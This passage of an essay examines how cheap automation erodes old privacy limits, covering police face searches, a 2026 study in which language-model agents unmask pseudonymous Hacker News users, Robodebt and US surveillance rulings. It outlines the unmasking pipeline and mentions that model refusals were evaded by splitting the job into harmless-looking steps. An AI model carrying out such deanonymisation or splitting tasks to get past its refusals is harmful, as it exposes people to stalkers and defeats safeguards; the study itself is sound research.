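Police fingerprint cards mostly recorded people who had been arrested, whereas driver's license photographs include anyone who drives. American states took these photographs so that a police officer could compare the license with the person holding it. Many licensing departments later bought face-matching software to catch people applying for a second license under another name, which is close to the original purpose.

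Then the police asked to use it as well. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown University found that at least 26 states let police search license photographs by face or request such searches, and that about half of American adults were in a face recognition network that police could search. By 2019, one FBI unit could search or request searches of more than 641 million photographs, including license pictures from 21 states, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

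Like searching crime-scene fingerprints, searching driver's license photos is a new use of the records, because no detective could look through millions of portraits. The difference is that the difficulty of searching by hand protected drivers who had never been in trouble. They could count on not being in a police line-up, but now they are included whenever somebody runs a search.

Searching records for a new purpose can also undermine the reason they were collected. In 2019 The Washington Post reported that immigration officers had requested face searches in Utah, Vermont and Washington. All three states had offered driving permits or licenses to immigrants without legal status so that they would drive legally, and those immigrants had provided their photographs for the sake of road safety. State employees often ran the searches for the federal agency, so some chance of refusal remained.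 Vermont stopped in 2017, after civil liberties lawyers pointed out that state law forbade the practice.

### Unmasking by language models

A face search needs a photograph, and matching people by postal code needs structured data. People who write online under a pseudonym supply neither, and most have relied on nobody spending hours searching their old comments for clues to who they are. In early 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language model could do that search.

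Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their real names on LinkedIn. A model summarised each person's comments into a description, including details such as work history, interests and likely location. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the description to an AI agent with web search and asked it to identify the person. The agent named 226 people correctly, or 67%. It named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Four hours of a human investigator's time would cost $200 at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani allowed for an FBI agent. An organisation with $10 million could try to identify the people behind at least 2.5 million accounts.

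To see which steps mattered, the researchers also built a version without web search and tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. A model first extracted the useful details from each person's writing. The system turned these into embeddings, like those used to match faces, and picked the 100 nearest accounts. Another model chose the best of the 100, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave it a confidence score, so that the system could withhold low-confidence answers. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, and a method adapted from the Netflix work found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from using models to choose and check the matches.

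People who revealed little were much harder to find. In a test that used only comments about films on the site Reddit, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. (It was right in 90% of the matches it gave.)

The 67% figure probably overstates the danger to someone who is trying to hide. People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not being careful, and the researchers say their test profiles were easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They still expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over to real accounts. If so, answers about real accounts would be less reliable. For example, if the agent had found only 10% of the 338 users and still named 25 wrongly, it would have given 34 right answers and 25 wrong ones, making only 58% correct. An attacker could demand more confidence before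 accepting a name, but would then find fewer people. However, newer models have already replaced the ones in the experiment.

In a smaller test, the researchers tried the agent on people who were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had described their past research. It named 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 correct, though they could not be certain. A human investigator hired to identify a whistleblower for a company may refuse, and an AI model's refusal could partly replace that check. But this check is not dependable, since an earlier researcher had avoided refusals on the same interviews by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless.

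The researchers accept the factual part of the incremental argument, that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues and the models reduce the cost. They still conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. Unmasking is therefore one of the clearest cases of a lost limit, because the comments were always public and only the effort of reading them protected the people who wrote them. That effort also protected fraudsters and people who send anonymous threats, so losing it can help the police, but a stalker can pay the $4 just as easily.

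### Joining federal databases

American federal agencies have kept separate files partly because of the Privacy Act and partly out of habit. On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered them to share unclassified records with one another to the maximum extent the law allowed. The stated aims were to remove "information silos" and to stop waste, fraud and abuse. Much of the record linking that followed needed only ordinary matching software, which still counts as an AI layer in the broad sense.

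Some linking of separate records raises few concerns. In January 2025, the Treasury announced that it had prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments during a five-month trial in which it checked its payments against Social Security's full death records. The government had never meant to pay dead people, and the difficulty of checking had not protected anyone entitled to the money.

The changes to SAVE, a system benefits offices had used for decades to check individual applicants' immigration status, went further. Offices usually looked applicants up by a number from their immigration papers. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records and let state officials upload long lists of people. NPR reported that June that election officials could check the citizenship of nearly everyone on a voter roll, including people born in the United States,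 who had mostly been outside the system. No earlier federal system could do this, so the use is new even though the records already existed.

Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". That is about one voter in 6,600, which is some evidence against the claim that noncitizens register in large numbers. Some of the people flagged were citizens. In Travis County, officials said that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered. One known weakness is that Social Security often records citizenship when it issues a number and may not learn that someone has since naturalised. An out-of-date entry did little harm while the agency used it for its own work, but once the records were linked to SAVE, it could lead to a letter giving a voter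 30 days to prove citizenship or lose their registration.

Tax records are the clearest case in which people's reason to expect confidentiality failed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, and federal law since 1976 has kept those returns confidential, with exceptions that include some criminal investigations. In April 2025 the government agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could ask the IRS for addresses. ICE sent about 1.28 million names that summer and received roughly 47,000 addresses. Courts disagreed about whether this was lawful, and one judge halted it in November. In February 2026 an IRS official told that judge's court that the agency had improperly disclosed thousands of people's information. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the address it has for each person, partly to ensure that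 both agencies mean the same person, but in these cases ICE's address had been missing or incomplete.

The government can argue that immigration law has to be enforced too, and that one agency should not withhold an address from another. That may be a good reason to change the confidentiality rule, but the old assurance would still be false for the people who filed because of it.

The IRS case also shows how separate files let officials refuse a request. ICE had to ask someone at the IRS for the data. Career officials resisted for weeks, and the acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, decided to leave within days of the agreement. This delayed the sharing but did not prevent it, so the check was weak. With a permanent link between the two databases, an ICE officer could look up the address without asking anyone at the IRS.

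## Public offices: from officials' judgment to automatic decisions

Officials at the IRS could hold up the request for addresses because it had to pass through them. Most officials use the same kind of power in smaller ways. A clerk who accepts a late form, or a police officer who gives a warning instead of a fine, decides how the government actually treats someone. An AI layer takes over some of these decisions, so its effect depends on how officials made them before.

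### What officials decide

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion, or freedom to judge how a rule applies to a case. Lipsky argues that their decisions, routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature may create a benefit, but a caseworker decides whether a document missing from an application matters.

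Detailed rules do not necessarily reduce officials' discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could consistently follow only the most basic ones. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they chose whom to arrest. Lipsky expected discretion to last because many situations are too complicated for written instructions, and because the public wants officials to notice when a case is unusual.

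Staff also have their own interests. They may think a policy is wrong or want to get through the day's work, and their managers have limited means of making them comply. Lipsky therefore treated some resistance to instructions as normal. This matters for the test of lost refusal because an office staffed by people can resist to some extent even if nobody planned it.

Lipsky acknowledged these officials' faults. Prison guards filed reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean a dirty look, and overworked staff fell back on favouritism and stereotypes. Still, Lipsky did not think society was ready to leave such decisions to machines. By then, officials in one Dutch ministry had been handing decisions over to machines for more than a decade.

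### From the counter to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed the Dutch office that awarded student grants. Its officers originally knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. On occasion the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

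Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. To print decisions automatically, the office needed standard categories of decision, which required standard ways of assessing students and therefore standard information about them. By the early 1980s officers were formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law removed that step, clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. Later the students began to enter their own data, so the clerks' typing jobs started to disappear too.

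Dutch speeding fines changed faster. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case. From 1990, a camera took the picture and a central agency mailed a fixed fine, usually without anyone assessing the circumstances. Drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing had sometimes paid less, but the new law did not allow such reductions.

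Bovens and Zouridis described three stages:

| Stage | What the computer does | What officials do | Who is central to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Stores information | Judge each case | Caseworkers |
| Screen-level | Assesses cases | Fill in forms on screen, accept proposals | Production managers |
| System-level | Decides and carries out the decision | Maintain the system, answer questions, hear objections | System designers |

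At the last stage, the power to interpret the law belongs to the designers, lawyers and policy staff who turn it into a program. They have to decide what a vague term means and which other databases to consult. For example, somebody had to convert the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into a formula, and a court later rejected the result. A designer's odd reading of a rule affects everyone, rather than just one caseworker's clients, until somebody changes the program. Such a reading can also be easier to correct, since one change fixes every future case.

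Automation brought real gains. Decisions no longer depended on whether an officer looked out of the window and saw that a student had a car. A student who receives a grant by right is probably better off than one who depends on an officer's favour. Bovens and Zouridis cited research in similar agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply coded rules) fully supported them. Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large offices that apply detailed rules to thousands of routine cases, and did not assume that the same change would happen in nursing or policing.

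Bovens and Zouridis nevertheless concluded that both agencies had completely changed in nature. By the four tests they were right, because neither agency still needed staff who could make an exception. Parliament passed new laws, so the agencies were not relying on an old approval. But they found that politicians had approved the rule changes and the computers without explicitly debating whether they wanted the transformation.

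### Robodebt

Australia automated decisions about welfare debts with far worse results. For years, its Department of Human Services had compared the earnings benefit recipients reported with those their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers took the 20,000 or so files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file and contacted the recipient, and if that didn't explain the difference, they required the employer to provide detailed pay records. They could raise a debt only after these checks.

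In 2015 the government approved a plan to review 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years. The plan was part of a package that ministers expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Services Australia, the department's successor, calls the scheme the Income Compliance Program, but it is generally known as Robodebt.

A royal commission, a type of independent public inquiry, investigated the scheme and published its report in July 2023. The commission's overview, which appears in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), identifies five differences from the old check:

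- The tax office's figure, which used to start an inquiry, could now be enough to prove a debt.
- Recipients had to disprove the figure, whereas officers used to gather the evidence.
- If a recipient provided nothing better, the system automatically averaged the reported income over the period.
- Nearly everything would happen online, with as little work for staff as possible.
- The reviews went back about five years, not one.

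After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year.

The letters asked people to explain earnings from years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to raise most debts against people who had not replied. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. Replying could also be risky, because people who confirmed that their annual total was correct got no warning that the system would average it.

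### Why averaging failed

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $13,000 during 13 fortnights of full-time work, then studies for the other 13 fortnights of the year, earning nothing and correctly claiming benefits. Averaging spreads the money over all 26 fortnights, at $500 each. Under a rule invented here to keep the numbers simple, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. The system calculates an overpayment of $175 for each fortnight of study, or $2,275 in total. With the 10% penalty that the department added to debts, the student is charged about $2,500 despite having reported everything correctly.

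Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage over exactly the period that the employer reported. It gives wrong results for people whose earnings vary, and many people claim benefits because their earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to these errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

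### How long correction took

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised doubts in late 2014 about whether averaging was lawful. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. By January 2017 the press was running many stories about people with wrong debts. Ministers replied that the system had not changed at all. Anyone could have seen that this incremental argument was false by comparing the old check with the new one.

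The outside checks were also weak. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, accepted that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the information available. Tribunal members cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this more easily because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, but nobody asked them to finish the opinion.

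Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That November, more than three years after the full launch, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts, with a total of $1.751 billion. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its investigation of six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. In September, parliament passed a law about settlement payments to victims, according to the page *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a site that tracks Australian legislation.

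### How much of this was automation?

In 2015, a manual version of the scheme had already raised debts from the tax office's figures when people did not reply. Moving the burden of proof was therefore a policy that officials could have applied without computers. But at 20,000 files a year, they would have needed 43 years to complete the first 866,857 reviews. Automation made the policy possible on a large scale and removed the step at which an officer might have discovered that a mismatch was innocent.

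Robodebt passes three of the tests. Before it, officers had time to investigate only the most suspicious cases, which protected everyone else. Data matching had been accepted because it only started an inquiry, and this was no longer true. Refusal by officers also became much less effective. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, sent senior managers detailed warnings in 2017, but the system could raise debts without her agreement.

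A lawyer in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* pointed out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, and its most harmful calculation was a division. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called the system "extremely rigid", because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them. A more capable program might have detected that a student's earnings stopped each February, but it would still have produced wrong debts if its owners had set it to treat a failure to reply as proof.

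Michigan made similar mistakes with unemployment benefits. From 2013 to 2015, a system called MiDAS searched for discrepancies and accused claimants of fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. One of its rules spread earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that MiDAS had decided 40,195 fraud cases by itself, and that 85% of these decisions were wrong.

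Automation can also help people who would otherwise get nothing. Portugal offers poor households a discount on electricity, but most eligible households did not apply. In July 2016 the government began to match electricity customers with tax and social security records and apply the discount automatically. The number of households receiving it rose from roughly 150,000 to more than 700,000 by the end of the year.

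Finding people who never applied is a new use of these records, so this was also a change of character, and it seems a good one. The difficulty of applying had protected nobody, except perhaps whoever paid for the discount, and a household that the system missed could still apply. A household that received the discount by mistake lost nothing, whereas a Robodebt error could bring a debt collector to someone's door. The Portuguese system also made the government establish the facts, as Australia's old manual check had done.

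### Does a person still decide?

IDM's article sums up the Robodebt report as "There should have been a human in the loop". One premise of the incremental argument is that a human is still in the loop. Whether that person protects anybody depends on how much time they have and what they can see.

The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example. State laws generally require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a program that compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay, and sent the mismatches to its doctors to sign. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

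Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool for fairly cheap, routine procedures, and that it affected payment for treatment patients had already received. The stakes were lower than if the doctors had been refusing surgery, but 1.2 seconds is still too short for a medical review. The doctors were legally responsible for the refusals, but in practice the program made the decisions.

People also defer to computers when they have more time. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it includes both following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem that the computer fails to report. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in a 1999 experiment with students on a simulated flying task. When the automatic aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the ordinary instruments.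 When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the other instruments showed that it was wrong. The participants were students rather than trained officials, but they made these errors without a backlog or a manager counting their decisions.

In the research on legal quality that Bovens and Zouridis cited, most errors occurred where an expert system gave incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggested that the screen-level office might therefore be the worst of the three. If so, a town that adds a program to an office and keeps the staff as a safeguard could end up with more errors than if it had automated everything or nothing. In Michigan, staff took some part in another 22,589 fraud decisions, and 44% of those were wrong. This is about half the error rate of the computer alone, although the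 two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

Some officials do catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores calls about possible child neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in a 2020 study that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The staff spoke to callers or read their reports, and could look at the family's records, so they had other information to compare with the score.

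Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He thought the policies could make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use flawed programs. The Allegheny study suggests that this is too pessimistic for some offices, but requiring only a human signature is not enough.

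### What would make review real

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the computer's. An official reviewing 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which may be enough to confirm that a form has a signature but not to work out someone's earnings over a year. The reviewer also needs the original evidence, and must be able to reject a recommendation without having to give a fuller justification than for accepting it. For serious decisions, it probably helps if the official forms a provisional view before seeing the computer's recommendation.

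An agency can measure whether review works by planting errors. If it adds 20 cases it knows are wrong to every 1,000 real ones and reviewers stop five of the 20, they are catching 25% of errors. If 3% of the real recommendations are also wrong, reviewers will miss errors in about 2.25% of them. The test costs little, and Michigan's officials would have learned far more from it than from a statement that staff were involved. A low rate of disagreement between reviewers and the program proves nothing by itself, because the program may be very good or the reviewers very tired.

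Financial incentives can undo these arrangements. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began a six-state trial in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician must make each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the savings, so they have a reason to keep the clinician's review short unless Medicare penalises wrong refusals heavily enough.

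Reviewing individual cases also cannot repair a bad rule. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision trees and to have hardship clauses that let people raise circumstances the system does not recognise. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, public explanations in plain language, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. A bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 would, with some exceptions, prevent agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Such a law might not have stopped Robodebt in 2015, because the scheme's designers could have described averaging as arithmetic rather than discretion.

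### Motors on old shafts

The best historical evidence for the incremental side comes from factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David asked why computers had done so little for productivity, and compared them with electric motors. A typical American factory of the 1880s had one large steam engine or water wheel that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Central power stations opened early in that decade, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they did not reach half until the 1920s.

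Many owners who bought motors used them to turn shafts for whole groups of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of these motors statistically accounted for about half of the increase. Owners had been slow to switch partly because their old factories still worked, so replacing them early did not pay.

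Adding AI to an otherwise unchanged office is like fitting a motor to an old shaft. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and counts even those as "normal". In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy.

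British trials of office software fit this view. About 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024 and reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade, which evaluated its own use of Copilot over the same period, found no robust evidence that the time savings were raising productivity. The versions tested are now well behind the best models, and better models may save more time. But a department that still needs four people to approve each letter will not send it out much sooner.

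The evidence supports a forecast that benefits will come slowly. It is weaker support for the claim that an AI layer leaves an office's character unchanged, because David measured output and not changes in people's protections. Robodebt's savings fell far short of the forecast, and the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. But within weeks of its full launch, the scheme had changed who had to prove what. Organisations can also change quickly. The full launch came only 19 months after the minister approved the idea in February 2015.

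Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed. Their example is drug testing, where they want to know whether trials could be faster, not just whether trials slow AI down. The same question applies to public offices, though a slow step is sometimes useful. When an officer rang a recipient about a mismatch, the call slowed the process but also stopped the department from sending that person a false debt.

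Britain's Home Office tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved officials 23 minutes a case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The department removed these from the trial. An official still decides each claim and can catch a bad summary by reading the interview, but the tool saves time by sparing officials that reading.

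## How US courts have judged old surveillance made cheap

Most police technology saves time, and American judges have disagreed since the 1980s about whether saving enough of it can make a lawful practice unconstitutional. Their cases involve radio beepers, phone records, aeroplanes and license plate readers, and only the latest involve AI. In each case, the police relied on an old permission to watch someone in public or to ask a company about a customer, but used it in a way that would previously have been too expensive. The U.S. Supreme Court's latest ruling on the subject is *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerns phone location data.

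### The beeper

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police in Minnesota hid a radio beeper in a container of chloroform, which they suspected the buyers would use to make drugs. They followed the car carrying it into Wisconsin, lost the signal, and picked it up again from a helicopter near a cabin that housed a drug laboratory. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads and the beeper only helped the officers do what they could lawfully have done by eye.

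The defendant, Leroy Knotts, warned that this reasoning would let the police track any citizen around the clock. The justices replied that if "dragnet type" practices ever appeared, they could decide then whether "different constitutional principles" applied. Police departments have since cited the case for the rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, while defendants point out that the justices expressly declined to approve tracking everyone.

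### Four weeks of GPS

The 28 days of tracking that Bankston and Soltani priced come from *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police in Washington had attached a GPS device to a car used by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine. An appeals court ruled for Jones in 2010 with an argument that became known as the mosaic theory. The judges reasoned that strangers may see any one of a person's journeys, but nobody sees all of them, and together they reveal things that no single journey does. Someone who knows all of a person's journeys can work out whether that person goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is unfaithful to a spouse.

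All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the majority relied on a narrower reason, that the officers had trespassed on the car by attaching the device. Five justices, in two separate opinions, would have found a search even without the trespass. Samuel Alito, writing for four of the five, accepted that brief tracking was much like what the police had always done, but thought that four weeks was surely too long, without saying exactly where the limit was.

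### Opposite rulings on the same phone records

In December 2013, two trial judges ruled 11 days apart on the same surveillance programme and reached opposite conclusions. The National Security Agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and keeping them for five years. The records showed which numbers were connected, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The government relied mainly on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which police had recorded the numbers that one robbery suspect dialled. The Supreme Court had held that this was not a search, because callers voluntarily give those numbers to the phone company. Under this "third-party doctrine", people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to others.

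Judge Richard Leon, in Washington, thought a few days of one suspect's call records had little in common with five years of everybody's, and found the programme probably unconstitutional. Judge William Pauley, in New York, thought *Smith* settled the matter. He reasoned that if the Fourth Amendment does not protect one call record, it does not apply to the collection of an enormous number of them.

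Pauley also stressed that analysts could look only at numbers connected to a suspicious one. This was a weak restriction, because they could follow connections for up to three steps. If each number had 100 contacts, three steps would reach a million numbers.

Neither ruling lasted. In 2015 one appeals court set aside Leon's order because the people suing had not shown that the agency had their records. Another found that the statute behind the programme did not authorise it, and so did not decide whether it was constitutional. Alito had suggested in *Jones* that legislators might be better placed than judges to deal with new surveillance. Congress did end the bulk collection in 2015, but only after a leak had made the programme public.

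### Four months of phone locations

The Supreme Court gave a fuller answer in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained records of the phone masts to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected. The records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. The court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining them was a search.

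The Court reasoned largely that following a suspect for a long time used to be difficult and expensive, so the police rarely did it and people reasonably expected them not to. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phone records removed this difficulty "with just the click of a button". The records also let the police look back at the movements of people who had not been suspects at the time. In terms of the four tests, the Court gave legal protection to a lost limit and objected to a new use. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because people who carry a phone do not really choose to share their location.

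Roberts called the decision narrow and said that it did not call ordinary security cameras into question. The majority held that police needed a warrant for seven days of location records and left shorter periods open. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the cutoff arbitrary. He also pointed out that bank records, which police can obtain without a warrant, can show whether someone visits a psychiatrist or gives money to a political group. The majority answered that location records are more revealing and less voluntary, but that difference may be less clear for someone who pays for everything by card.

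### Baltimore from the air

Three years later, a closely divided federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to planes that photographed Baltimore. The planes covered about 90% of the city for about 12 hours a day, and the police kept the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots. To identify a dot, someone had to trace it through earlier or later images to a place such as a home, or combine the images with other information.

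The planes collected nothing at night and sometimes little in bad weather, but the majority still thought the images amounted to a record of everyone's movements. In its view the blurring offered little protection, because one address could reveal whose travel had been recorded for weeks. The judges distinguished this from a security camera or an officer following somebody for a while, both of which people expect. They held that looking at the stored images would be a search, and that it was unconstitutional for the police to do so without a warrant.

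Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, argued that courts should give cities room to experiment with ways of dealing with crime. This was a serious argument in Baltimore, which has one of the highest murder rates in the country. By the time of the ruling, though, the city had stopped the flights because their results were mixed.

### Norfolk's blind spots

Plate readers are a harder case than the planes because they capture much less. Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's network of 176 Flock cameras, which use AI to read plates and to record features such as a car's colour and roof rack. In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*.

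The cameras stand in 75 clusters, some with one facing each way at a junction. Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road, or roughly 23 miles per cluster. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed the two residents' cars about 475 and 325 times. The system keeps images for 21 days, and in an average 21-day period it matched their full plates two to three times a day. On days with more than one match, the photographs were typically 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. Both cars were among the 5% that the system recorded most often.

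Davis compared this with the 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*, 30 to 50 times as many. Phone records had followed Carpenter almost everywhere, whereas Norfolk's system had "many thousands more blind spots than it has unblinking eyes". The system was like an aerial photograph of Baltimore covered with black paper that had 75 holes punched in it. The cameras might show that a driver attended a particular church, but so might a lawful camera on a pole outside. In Davis's view, the Constitution was concerned with tracking all or nearly all of a person's movements.

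The residents argued that the police could fill in the gaps with other evidence. Davis rejected this "jigsaw" theory because it would make collecting almost any useful clue a search. The more work detectives have to do to complete the picture, the less the cameras have revealed by themselves. This is a sensible limit, but it assumes that filling the gaps will remain hard work. An AI system that could combine plate scans with doorbell footage and card payments would do much of that work for the detectives.

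Davis did not say how many photographs would be too many, and wrote that it was "impossible to identify a static demarcation point". Davis wrote that the system could become unconstitutional some day, but "not today", and conceded in a footnote that cameras on every corner might produce something like the GPS tracking in *Jones*.

The ruling's scope is also limited. Nobody had searched the database for either resident's car, so the residents could challenge only the collection and storage of the images. Davis also considered, hypothetically, what a search of Norfolk's database could reveal, and still ruled for the city.

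### Two hours of phone data

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone beforehand, and the police had few other leads. They used a warrant to require Google to provide data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Many users had turned on a feature called Location History, which recorded their phones' positions about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

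In *Chatrie*, the government argued that the police had not needed the warrant, because two hours of movements reveal little about anyone's life. Five justices rejected this argument in June 2026, and a sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result for different reasons. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. With location data, the police can also choose such a place and see who went there.

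Kagan then wrote that it does not matter how much or how little the police obtain: "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies." An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house, and the court's best-known wiretap case involved 18 minutes of recordings. The two hours also came from a complete record. Police gain more from choosing afterwards exactly which hours they want than they lose by taking only two.

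The court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that the police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google has also moved these records onto users' own phones and can no longer answer such requests. But many other apps, including the Starbucks app, still collect locations, and police will now normally need a warrant to get those records.

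### The objections to *Chatrie*

Alito dissented, and Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined part of his opinion. He complained that the majority had used a case about an obsolete procedure, whose outcome its ruling could hardly affect, to make a general statement about privacy. He also maintained the distinction from *Jones* between brief and prolonged tracking. Two hours of tracking around a public building is much closer to an ordinary police tail than to four months of tracking.

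Like Kennedy, Alito asked why the police need a warrant for two hours of locations but not for years of bank records. A rule based on duration at least limited how much *Carpenter* disturbed older law, but the new rule may be hard to confine to phones. Barrett's dissent is in some ways more telling because she accepted *Carpenter*. She thought that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his movements in public and that *Carpenter* therefore did not help him.

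Gorsuch also asked why it is a search to get Chatrie's location from Google if an officer could lawfully have followed him for those two hours. The best reply is probably that no officer could have followed him, because nobody suspected him until after the robbery. To get the same information by old methods, the police would have needed to follow everyone near the credit union in advance. Gorsuch would have avoided the problem by treating the location history as Chatrie's own property, a kind of diary that Google kept for him. That works well for a phone, but it would give little protection to drivers, who don't own the photographs that the police take of their cars.

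### Plate readers since *Chatrie*

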